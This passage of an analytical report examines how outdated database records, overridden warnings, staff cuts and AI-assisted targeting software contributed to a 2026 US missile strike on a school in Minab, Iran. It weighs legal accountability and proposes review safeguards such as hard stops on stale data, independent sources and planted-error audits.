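| Target vetting | Yes, if the reviewers used new evidence | Central Command vetted targets before the war, but reportedly did not fully re-vet the old information |
| Target validation and legal review | Probably not, if reviewers trusted the record | The advice is not public |
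| Collateral damage estimation (CDE) | Possibly during the first steps, but not through the casualty arithmetic | No public source describes an estimate |
| Review by a civilian harm team | Probably | Nobody on a team reviewed the site |
| The commander's approval | Yes, by acting on a warning about old data | Commanders reportedly approved strikes despite such warnings |
| A last identification before launch | Only if someone was observing the site | Unknown, and a ship's crew firing a Tomahawk cannot see its target |

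Vetting was the check designed to catch this error. Central Command vetted targets before the war, but vetting helps little if the reviewers rely on the same database entry as everyone else.

Just Security makes a similar point about the lawyers. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) supplied the classification, and Central Command officers reportedly used it to produce coordinates without checking that it was current. A lawyer given a file describing an IRGC building would have correctly advised that such a building was a lawful target. But under US doctrine, targeting officers are expected to review all available intelligence, so Central Command shares responsibility with the DIA.

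The last row has received too little attention. In a drone strike, someone is usually watching the target and can see a child in the yard, though they sometimes miss one. A ship fires a Tomahawk at coordinates it has received. Unless a separate drone or satellite was watching the school that morning, using a Tomahawk removed the only identification check that could have used completely fresh evidence.

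### Whether a casualty estimate could have helped

No public source describes a casualty estimate for the Minab strike, so outsiders do not know whether anyone made one, what picture the analyst used, or what number the commander saw. The answers depend heavily on whether planners had recorded the school as the target or as a building next to the target.

The evidence suggests that the strike was aimed at the school building. The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran concluded that the building was "the intended point of impact". Jeffrey Lewis, a specialist in satellite imagery at Middlebury College, told NPR that the images showed "very precise targeting" and that the strike had hit almost every building in the compound. A missile that had missed the base would not have caused that pattern of damage.

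With the school recorded as a military target, an estimate that correctly followed the 2015 method would have counted no civilians inside. Just Security's legal analysis reaches a similar conclusion. If officers sincerely believed that the school was an empty military building, they might have found little risk to civilians and judged the strike proportionate, but that judgment would have rested on a false premise.

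Between 170 and 264 pupils were at the school that morning, depending on the source. If planners had recorded the school as a neighbour of the target and the analyst had counted every pupil as a casualty, even the lower figure would have been more than five times the limit of 30 that US forces used for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. An estimate that high would surely have prompted someone to ask for a night strike or a different aimpoint. A night strike might have spared the pupils even with the wrong label, but the actual estimate was zero, so nobody had a reason to wait.

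The procedure could still have exposed the error before the calculations began, because the old outline would have crossed a wall on a recent image. The search for nearby protected buildings was a second chance to catch it. A clinic in the same compound had been walled off between 2022 and 2023, and the strike hit it too. Finding the clinic would have shown that the record was out of date and given good reason to doubt its description of the school. Either nobody found the clinic, or somebody did and the strike went ahead anyway.

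### Old data, haste and staff cuts

Officials involved in the Pentagon inquiry blamed an accumulation of smaller decisions. Commentators have tended to blame a single cause, and some evidence supports each of the causes they have named.

The best-supported explanation for the strike is an outdated database record. If the database had described the building as a school, the strike would almost certainly not have happened, however rushed the planners were and whatever software they used. Lewis suggested this explanation to NPR within days of the attack, noting that US and Israeli teams had thousands of Iranian targets to keep current. It also doesn't require assuming that anyone wanted to hit children.

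But an old record explains how the error began better than it explains why no one caught it. Armed forces have several checks partly because records go out of date. The 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade had already shown that these checks can fail when reviewers rely on the same outdated record.

Political haste could explain why the later checks failed. The administration chose the date and scale of the attack, and according to CNN's sources, commanders overrode the warnings to keep up. A slower campaign might still have attacked the same building, because the record had already been wrong for years, but it would have left more time to act on the warnings.

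The staff cuts probably made the error more likely to get through, but the public evidence does not show that they were decisive. They removed people who might have looked at independent evidence, which the inquiry's officials treated as a gap. But even with a full team, Central Command could have left it out of the planning, or a reviewer might have missed the school.

Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmail Baghaei, called the attack deliberate and said it was partly meant to tie up Iranian forces with rescue work. Hala Rharrit, a former US diplomat, also found it hard to believe that so many layers of review could fail by accident. The failures are less surprising if the layers all relied on the same faulty record. Nobody has published evidence that a planner knew the building was a school and chose it for that reason.

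### How much of the blame belongs to AI

Some headlines have gone much further than the evidence. NDTV wrote that the Pentagon knew its overreliance on AI was behind the tragedy, but the officials in Bloomberg's report named AI as one of several causes. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, in The New Indian Express, is more careful and says that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack the school.

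The school's classification came from a database, not from a model that identified it as a base from an image. A team working by hand from the same database would quite likely have listed it too. Officials told reporters in March that an AI error was an unlikely cause, according to Just Security.

Still, the software may have contributed in two ways. First, it helped staff prepare a very large target list quickly, which made the scale of the opening attack more manageable and reduced the time anyone spent with the underlying files. Second, it may have encouraged automation bias, because people who believe that software is checking for stale data have less reason to check for it themselves.

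Just Security raises a related possibility, that software such as Maven "laundered" the old label by giving it a "false aura of analytical confidence". A planner might have been more suspicious of a ten-year-old database entry than of the same entry shown on a current map among recommended targets. But if users could see the out-of-date warnings that CNN reported, the system had not completely hidden the record's age. Public accounts do not establish whether those warnings appeared in Maven or only in the databases behind it.

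Palantir disclaimed responsibility for the underlying data and told Bloomberg that there was no evidence its software was at fault. This is a fair answer to the claim that Maven misidentified the school, but a less convincing one to the claim that people misunderstood what Maven did, since a supplier has some responsibility for making its product's limits clear. Palantir has since added a check for inconsistent intelligence, which shows that such a check was technically possible, but not that Palantir had promised one earlier.

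Maven also reportedly used Anthropic's language model Claude at the time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision. He also said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, and no public account has established whether it played one.

Cooper made a similar defence for Central Command, saying that AI helped staff process large amounts of information quickly while humans kept the final authority over what to attack. That may well be true of Minab, in which case a person approved the target but could have corrected the error only by seeing the evidence against the label or asking how old the label was.

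AI looks like a contributing factor in the error rather than its source. That judgment could change if investigators find that Maven's own processing gave the site a high ranking, or that reviewers skipped a check because they thought the software had done it.

### What Washington has said and released

President Trump at first blamed Iran, which has no Tomahawks. By July he was telling Fox News that he doubted anybody would "ever be able to say what happened there". Hegseth first responded that the United States was investigating and that "we, of course, never target civilian targets". In September a senior administration official repeated to Bloomberg that the country does not target civilians. Both denials address the accusation that the attack was deliberate, but not that planners failed to check.

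Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that US forces were responsible, officials told Bloomberg. The New York Times reported on 11 March that a preliminary military inquiry had reached the same conclusion. Cooper appointed an Air Force general from outside Central Command to carry out the full investigation, who submitted the findings in April. Cooper told Congress in May that he was committed to transparency. The Pentagon still had not released the report by late November 2026.

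By early July, nobody had ordered the third stage of the standard battle damage assessment, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which summarised another CNN report. In that stage, analysts, usually from the DIA, study all the available intelligence about a strike. Staff had completed the first two stages within a week, establishing whether the missiles had hit and damaged their intended target.

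CNN's sources gave conflicting reasons. One said the review could not run alongside an independent investigation. Another said the Pentagon wanted to avoid a repeat of June 2025, when a DIA assessment contradicted Trump's claim that US strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capabilities. The DIA's director later lost his job. The first reason is a normal legal precaution, but it became less persuasive once the outside general submitted the findings. An official told CNN that the review has been delayed since then because layers of mistakes going back years had to be examined.

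Central Command "locked down" what investigators had learned from interviews and gave only a few officers access, the sources said, while other commanders were still launching strikes against Iran. If similarly outdated records had put other schools on target lists, those commanders might not have been told how the Minab school came to be on one. In April, Democratic senators asked Hegseth whether staff had used AI to develop the target and whether the Pentagon would share its final report with Congress and the public.

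### Negligence, recklessness and war crimes

Human Rights Watch (2026) argued in March that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. Amnesty International called the strike unlawful and wanted investigators to consider whether it was a reckless, indiscriminate attack and therefore a war crime. Amnesty also called on Iran to move civilians away from military sites where feasible.

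In September, the UN's fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, in Minab and in a strike that killed 22 people in the town of Lamerd, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The mission concluded that the US had failed to do everything feasible to verify the school's status, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". Its report is not binding, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard of proof than a criminal conviction requires.

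The Pentagon declined to comment. White House spokeswoman Anna Kelly replied that the UN Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights" and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. Kelly did not say in her reply whether anyone had verified the target.

In March, Just Security had been more doubtful that the strike was a war crime. It found the strike hard to reconcile with the duty to take feasible precautions, because the building was fixed in place and commercial images showed its conversion. But it argued that prosecutors under the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, generally have to prove intent and knowledge. An attack based on an old database entry would fall well short of that standard if nobody involved knew that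 the building was a school.

The disagreement is mostly about what the people who approved the strike knew. Commanders are negligent if they fail to notice a risk that a careful commander would have seen, and reckless if they are aware of a substantial risk and go ahead anyway. Just Security wrote before CNN reported the overridden warnings. Those warnings make recklessness more plausible but don't establish it, because a warning that a record is old is much less specific than a warning that children are inside. The number of flagged records also matters, since commanders could have seen a warning on hundreds of valid targets.

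Just Security argued that a charge of dereliction of duty under US military law was more realistic. Prosecutors would have to show that a service member had a duty, knew or should have known about it, and failed to carry it out, but not that anyone meant to hit a school. This would still be hard, since the failures stretched over at least seven years and involved many people. The law also covers only people in uniform, so it would not apply to a civilian analyst who left the record unchanged.

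In *The United States’ Missile Strike on Minab Elementary School Part II*, published in November, Amann and Dannenbaum (2026) considered US accountability under the law of armed conflict. Iran said the same month that it had begun legal action in the United States and four European countries and was considering a case at the International Criminal Court. Any court that hears a case will need the target's file, including the date of the image, the text of any warning and the names of those who approved the strike.

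## Keeping the checks effective at higher speed

Before the Minab strike, the Pentagon's target-development platform carried alerts telling staff to re-verify old information, but commanders set them aside. Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, quotes one of CNN's sources as saying "It was obviously old info." Analysts had reportedly updated mobile and higher-threat sites first and left fixed ones, including the school, largely unverified. Checking mobile sites first makes sense because a missile launcher can move within days, but a building's use can also change, and checking fixed sites last leaves their descriptions among the oldest on the list when a war begins.

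Armed forces could take several measures to keep the checks effective at higher speed. The times given below are rough estimates for a trained person with the files already open. Most of the evidence for these measures comes from past failures or other fields rather than from trials on real targets.

### Stopping when the data are too old

A commander can ignore an alert, but a hard stop keeps the target out of the next stage until someone deals with the problem. The hard stop needs to check when the newest image was taken and when a person last confirmed from evidence what the building is. The 90-day guideline in the 2015 US rulebook, the latest public edition, covers only the image.

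A hard stop catches outdated records, but it doesn't prevent an analyst from mistaking a school for a barracks in a recent image. If clicking "reviewed" resets a record's date, staff in a hurry will also click it to get past the stop without checking the record. The date should change only when someone attaches a new image or report and writes down what it shows.

Clearing one stopped target might take two hours if recent imagery exists, and days if a satellite has to take new pictures. Troops under fire can't wait that long, so commanders need an override. A reasonable one would apply to a single target and require a named officer to write down a reason. Commands should also count the overrides, because if officers override nine stops in ten, the stops are working only as alerts.

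The Minab strike is the best evidence for this measure, because alerts alone did not stop it. Officers in that much of a hurry might have overridden a hard stop too, but one of them would have had to sign an override for that particular building.

### A second source that does not feed the first

The best protection against a wrong database entry is evidence from outside the database, such as a public map, a school's website or a recent commercial satellite image. In Minab, the school's website alone would probably have been enough to reveal the error. A person can check one recent image and search one map in about four minutes, and software can search a map for every target on a list in seconds.

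This independence is easy to lose. If staff train an image-recognition model on the database's old labels, the model may repeat the database's mistakes and seem to confirm them. Looking up 1,000 sets of coordinates on a public website may also reveal the target list to whoever runs the site, so planners would need to download the map of the whole country and search it on their own network.

An enemy could mark a barracks as a school on a public map, so a target that matches a protected site should go to a person for review instead of being cancelled automatically. Public maps also have gaps, so the absence of a match should count as very weak evidence that the target is not a protected site.

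### Naming the building before seeing the label

Software can keep reviewers from anchoring on a label such as "barracks" by hiding it until they have viewed the image and outline and recorded what they think the building is. If their answer differs from the label, the case goes to a second analyst with access to other evidence.

Many buildings look alike from above, so reviewers should be able to answer "can't tell", and that answer should also send the target for more work. The queue should include ordinary buildings that nobody has proposed attacking. Otherwise reviewers will soon learn that "military" is nearly always the expected answer.

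At four minutes each, checking 1,000 targets takes about 67 hours of work. Adding one ordinary building for every target doubles that to about 133 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 17 analysts, which is a small staff for the opening day of a war.

The evidence is indirect because the aircraft experiments had no group that saw the label first. A command could run that comparison by showing a random half of its own reviewers the label first.

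### Mandatory vetting

Making vetting compulsory, which the April 2026 targeting doctrine does not do, would guarantee that an analyst with doubts gets a hearing.

Having analysts from several agencies review each target probably takes more staff time than any other measure here. If analysts from three agencies each spend an hour on each of 1,000 targets, they need 3,000 hours, or 375 eight-hour working days. This review is also not reliable on its own, since the reviews before the strikes on the Minab school and the Belgrade embassy did not catch either error.

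A rule that required only "vetting" would therefore have changed little in either case. An effective rule would require someone to bring evidence from outside the target's file, and would make the approval expire when the underlying data are out of date. A command short of staff could start by applying it to fixed sites near homes and public roads.

### Limits on how many targets one person reviews

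The journalist Katrina Manson reports that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before the Pentagon added large language models and 5,000 afterward, according to GZERO Media (2026). Reviewing 5,000 targets a day would take 1,250 people working eight-hour shifts if each review lasted two hours, but only 42 if each lasted four minutes. If nobody sets a limit, the length of a review depends on how many reviewers are on duty.

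A limit of four targets per shift would leave two hours for each. If the queue grew, the commander would have to add reviewers, postpone strikes or openly lower the standard. The limit would give reviewers time to trace the original report or phone someone who knows the town. A command should specify such steps too, because the limit wouldn't catch any errors by itself, and laboratory studies found that forcing people to slow down did not help them find rare objects.

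This would take fewer people than it might seem. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the number of targets struck in Iran at 13,000 by the one-month mark, or about 430 a day. Reviewing each for two hours would have required about 108 reviewers a day. Many of those strikes were probably too urgent for a long review, and reviewers need training. But 108 people is a small staff for a war of that size, so a lack of people is a weak excuse for rushing reviews of planned targets.

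### Logs of what reviewers did

A useful log records which documents a reviewer opened, how long the review took, what the reviewer decided and why. Software can collect most of this, and writing a reason takes perhaps a minute. The log can reveal 20-second reviews or a reviewer who never opens the image, but it can't show whether a particular approval was right. Recorded review times can also be too long, because people can leave a file open while doing something else. A quota for rejections would mostly produce pointless ones.

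The US military has lacked even basic records of whether it used AI in a strike. Weeks after strikes in Iraq in February 2024, a senior official boasted that AI had helped identify the targets. Central Command later said it "did not know" whether AI had been involved, according to Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’*.

Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, urged Congress in September 2026 to consider whether anyone can audit an AI system's decisions afterward. Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) reports his warning that it can be hard to reconstruct how a complex system produced a recommendation. The log should therefore save what was on the reviewer's screen, because the software may produce different output when an investigator reruns it.

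If a log records 500 approvals and no rejections, the targets may all have been sound, or the reviewer may have stopped checking.

### Planting known errors

Airports test screeners by inserting images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags. A targeting staff could run a similar test with false target files. An auditor could choose a building that people on the ground have confirmed is used as a school, hide its location, attach an old military label and put the file in the queue.

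A planted file must never reach a weapon. It is safest to run the test on a separate copy of the system, though reviewers may then guess that they are being tested. If auditors use the live queue, they must remove every planted file straight after the review, and a second person must confirm the removal before any target list goes forward.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that auditors plant 50 errors among 1,000 files and reviewers catch 31:

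| Planted error | Planted | Caught | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new wall crosses the old outline | 20 | 18 | 90% |
| A listed school has slightly wrong coordinates | 15 | 11 | 73% |
| A whole base has become a school, with the same walls | 15 | 2 | 13% |
| All errors | 50 | 31 | 62% |

With only 50 errors, the 95 percent confidence interval for the overall figure runs from about 48 to 74 percent, so a fall from 62 percent to 56 percent the next month would be very weak evidence of a real decline.

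The total also depends on which errors the auditors plant. If they had planted 40 of the first kind and 5 of each of the others, the same reviewers would have caught about 40 of the 50, or 81 percent. A command could raise its score by planting easier errors, which is a good reason to have outsiders write some of them. The 13 percent is the most useful number in the table, because more time with the same image probably wouldn't raise it much, but checking a map or a website might.

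Catching 31 of the 50 errors is impressive only if the reviewers also approved sound targets, since someone who rejects everything would catch all 50. If they also rejected 62 percent of the sound targets, they did no better than chance. Rejecting only 2 percent of them would show that the reviewers could tell sound targets from flawed ones.

The audit can support a rough estimate of the real errors that got through. Suppose reviewers also rejected 12 real targets that later proved to be wrong. If real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones:

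real errors in the queue = 12 ÷ 0.62 ≈ 19

About 7 wrong targets would then have passed, or 4 to 13 given the uncertainty in the catch rate. The true number is probably higher, because auditors plant kinds of errors they already know about, and because planting 50 of them makes errors more common than usual, which tends to make people better at finding them. Spreading the planted files over several months can reduce the second problem.

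The same 50 files can be used to test whether two checks are independent. Suppose a second reviewer, who doesn't know the first one's answers, catches 30. The first reviewer misses 38 percent of the files and the second misses 40 percent, so if their misses were unrelated, both would miss about 8 of the same files (50 × 0.38 × 0.40). If both actually miss 17, the second reviewer has caught only two files that the first missed.

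Auditors should also follow what happens to the 31 rejected files. If colleagues successfully argue for putting 8 of them back on the target list, the process has stopped only 23.

Building 50 convincing files at two hours each would take 100 hours, and reviewing them at four minutes each would add just over three hours. Evans and colleagues did much the same with breast scans in a working hospital, which is good evidence that the method is practical.

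### Measuring the harm afterward

Planted errors test the reviewers, but only investigating real strikes can test the whole process, including mistakes that nobody thought to plant. *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures*, an independent assessment, treats these investigations as a way to learn for later operations, not only as an accounting exercise. They add no time before a strike, but each site may take days to investigate.

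The sample has to be fairly large. If investigators examine 100 randomly chosen strikes and find no harm to civilians in any of them, the true rate could still be about 3 percent. At that rate, about 390 of 13,000 strikes would have harmed civilians.

Outsiders have had difficulty measuring whether AI changed the harm to civilians, which shows why logs matter. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) uses records from the monitoring group Airwars on alleged US strikes in Somalia. Airwars counted 64 strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths in the two years before Project Maven's image recognition arrived there in December 2017, and 153 strikes and at least 79 civilian deaths in the two years after.

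Much of that increase came from the larger number of strikes, but deaths per strike also rose by about a third, from about 0.39 to 0.52. The Trump administration had also designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities" shortly before Maven arrived, which loosened the rules for strikes. The comparison therefore can't show that AI caused the extra deaths, but it also doesn't support the claim that early Maven made strikes safer. Since the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, Shabibi considers it nearly impossible to gather a large enough sample to settle the question.

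### Using software to look for errors

Software can do some of this checking better than people. It can search a whole country's maps overnight without the lapses in attention that boredom causes in people. CNA based its proposals for such software on past failures. Its *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation* describes an analysis of more than 2,000 incidents over 20 years, in which researchers traced each one to at least one of 12 pathways to harm.

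CNA (2024) groups the underlying failures into four types: breakdowns in communication and command, poor understanding of the civilian environment, cognitive bias and false assumptions, and failure to explore ways to reduce harm. Software looks most promising for understanding the civilian environment, because much of that work is finding and comparing information. It is less promising against false assumptions, because people may build the same assumptions into the software. CNA acknowledges that no tool will eliminate harm to civilians.

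Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven after the Minab strike. According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, a summary of Bloomberg's September 2026 reporting, the platform can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and help analysts decide whether a building is military or civilian. Staff also use more open-source information and must follow stronger procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike. One person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the new functions had already caught some anomalies.

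In June 2026 the Pentagon also introduced an effort to run checks of this kind with AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps on their own. The Los Angeles Times gives the example of an automated comparison with public sites such as Google Maps, which would flag a mismatch for a person to review.

Whether these functions help depends first on what evidence they use. A program that only rereads the target's file can find contradictions inside it, such as a recent image that conflicts with an old outline, but not a school that the file never mentions. The 2019 remark about Minab was in a separate tool, so even a perfect reading of the main database would have missed it. Searching maps and websites adds new evidence, so the open-source material is probably the most valuable of the reported changes. A second language model that reads the same file as the first adds much less, especially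 if both come from the same developer and tend to make the same mistakes.

Someone also has to act on the flag. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of 1,000 targets are wrong, and that the software flags 16 of them along with 10 percent of the 980 correct ones. Reviewers then have 114 flagged targets, about one in seven of which is wrong. Spending two hours on each takes 228 hours, compared with 2,000 for the full list. That saves a great deal of time, but it only helps if the reviewers do the work. If commanders get used to seeing six false alarms for every real one and approve all the flagged targets without review, the software won't have prevented any errors. The 4 wrong targets it missed may even be more likely to be struck than before, because staff could take the lack of a flag as a sign that a target is safe to strike.

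Maven can't change the military's authoritative databases, so a planner who removes a school from a target list may leave the wrong entry in place for the next planner. Every confirmed error needs a named person who must correct the source record by a set deadline.

There is little public evidence that the new functions work. An anonymous source reported "some anomalies" but not how many errors were caught or missed. CNA's Larry Lewis also told Newsweek that tools can speed up existing errors if nobody properly reviews their output. Planting errors would also be a fair test here, since auditors can give the same 50 files to the software, to the reviewers, and to both together.

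### What the rules require

Current US policy requires little of this. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's 2023 policy on autonomy in weapons, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that this standard has not been clearly defined. In addition, the directive is about weapons, whereas Maven mostly recommends targets that people then attack with ordinary missiles.

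The Pentagon's civilian harm policy is still officially in force, and federal law still requires the department to operate the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, but few people remain to carry out the policy. In May 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general found that staff had left or moved to other jobs, funding for a platform to manage data on civilian harm had ended, and the senior steering committee had stopped meeting.

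The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war but can't impose rules on states, argues that AI should support human judgement in decisions about force, not replace it. Since 2021, it has called for binding limits on autonomous weapons, including limits on the duration, area and scale of their use. A limit on scale would be directly relevant to target lists that are too long for their reviewers to check, but the Red Cross proposed it for weapons that select their own targets, which excludes most decision-support systems.

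Members of Congress proposed several sets of rules in 2026. The table relies mainly on the comparison in Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026):

| Proposal | Relevant requirement | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Senate defence bill | Records of target-selection data and logic, a repository of failures, and training in how to question and override the software | How much time a reviewer must have |
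| House defence bill | Incident reporting, and an updated directive that also covers software that influences decisions to use force | Most of the detail, which the Pentagon would write |
| HALO Act | An accountable commander for each engagement or class of engagements, and tests with a realistic civilian presence | How it would apply to software that only recommends targets |
| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act | Extra human review of uncertain or anomalous outputs | Whether that review uses new evidence |
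| AI Guardrails Act | Human judgement over lethal autonomous weapons, with waivers only if the system's error rate is no higher than a trained person's | What a trained person's error rate is |
| Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act | For five years, a check of each target against a source that AI did not exclusively generate | Whether that source is independent |

The last of these, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* (2026), comes closest to requiring an independent check. Its text requires a commander to verify the target with "a secondary source or data that is not exclusively generated by artificial intelligence". But the outdated database entry for Minab came from people, so a planner could have complied by checking Maven's recommendation against that entry. The bill would work better if it required a source that neither the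 software nor the target's file had used.

The bill also requires the Pentagon to report how far the new procedures have prevented or delayed the use of force. That would measure the procedures' downside, but unless the report separates wrong targets from valid ones, it would count stopping a strike on a school the same way as needlessly stopping one on a barracks.

Just Security points out that the Senate proposals do not specify how much time, information and independence a reviewer needs, and that none systematically requires an assessment of civilian harm for AI systems. The Senate bill would assign much of the testing to the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, although this year's budget request would cut that office's funds by two-thirds.

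None of this is law yet. By October 2026, the full House had passed its defence bill, but only a committee had approved the Senate's (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). In mid-November, Congress still had to negotiate and pass a final version (Legal 500, *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook*, 2026).

### Questions for anyone who says a human is in the loop

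"The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," the AI governance researcher Anna Mysyshyn told members of Congress in September 2026. Someone who has to judge such a claim could ask:

1. What was on the person's screen, and did it show when someone last confirmed what the building was?
2. Which piece of evidence came from outside the target database and the software that reads it?
3. How long did the person have for this target, and how many others did they review that day?
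4. When did this person last reject a target, and did it later return to the list?
5. How many planted errors did reviewers catch in the last audit, who wrote them, and how many sound targets did reviewers reject?
6. Who can override a warning about old data, and how often did they do so last month?
7. When a reviewer finds a wrong label, who corrects the original record, and by when?
8. How many strikes with an estimate of zero civilian casualties has anyone investigated on the ground?
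9. If the person had done nothing at all, would the strike have gone ahead?
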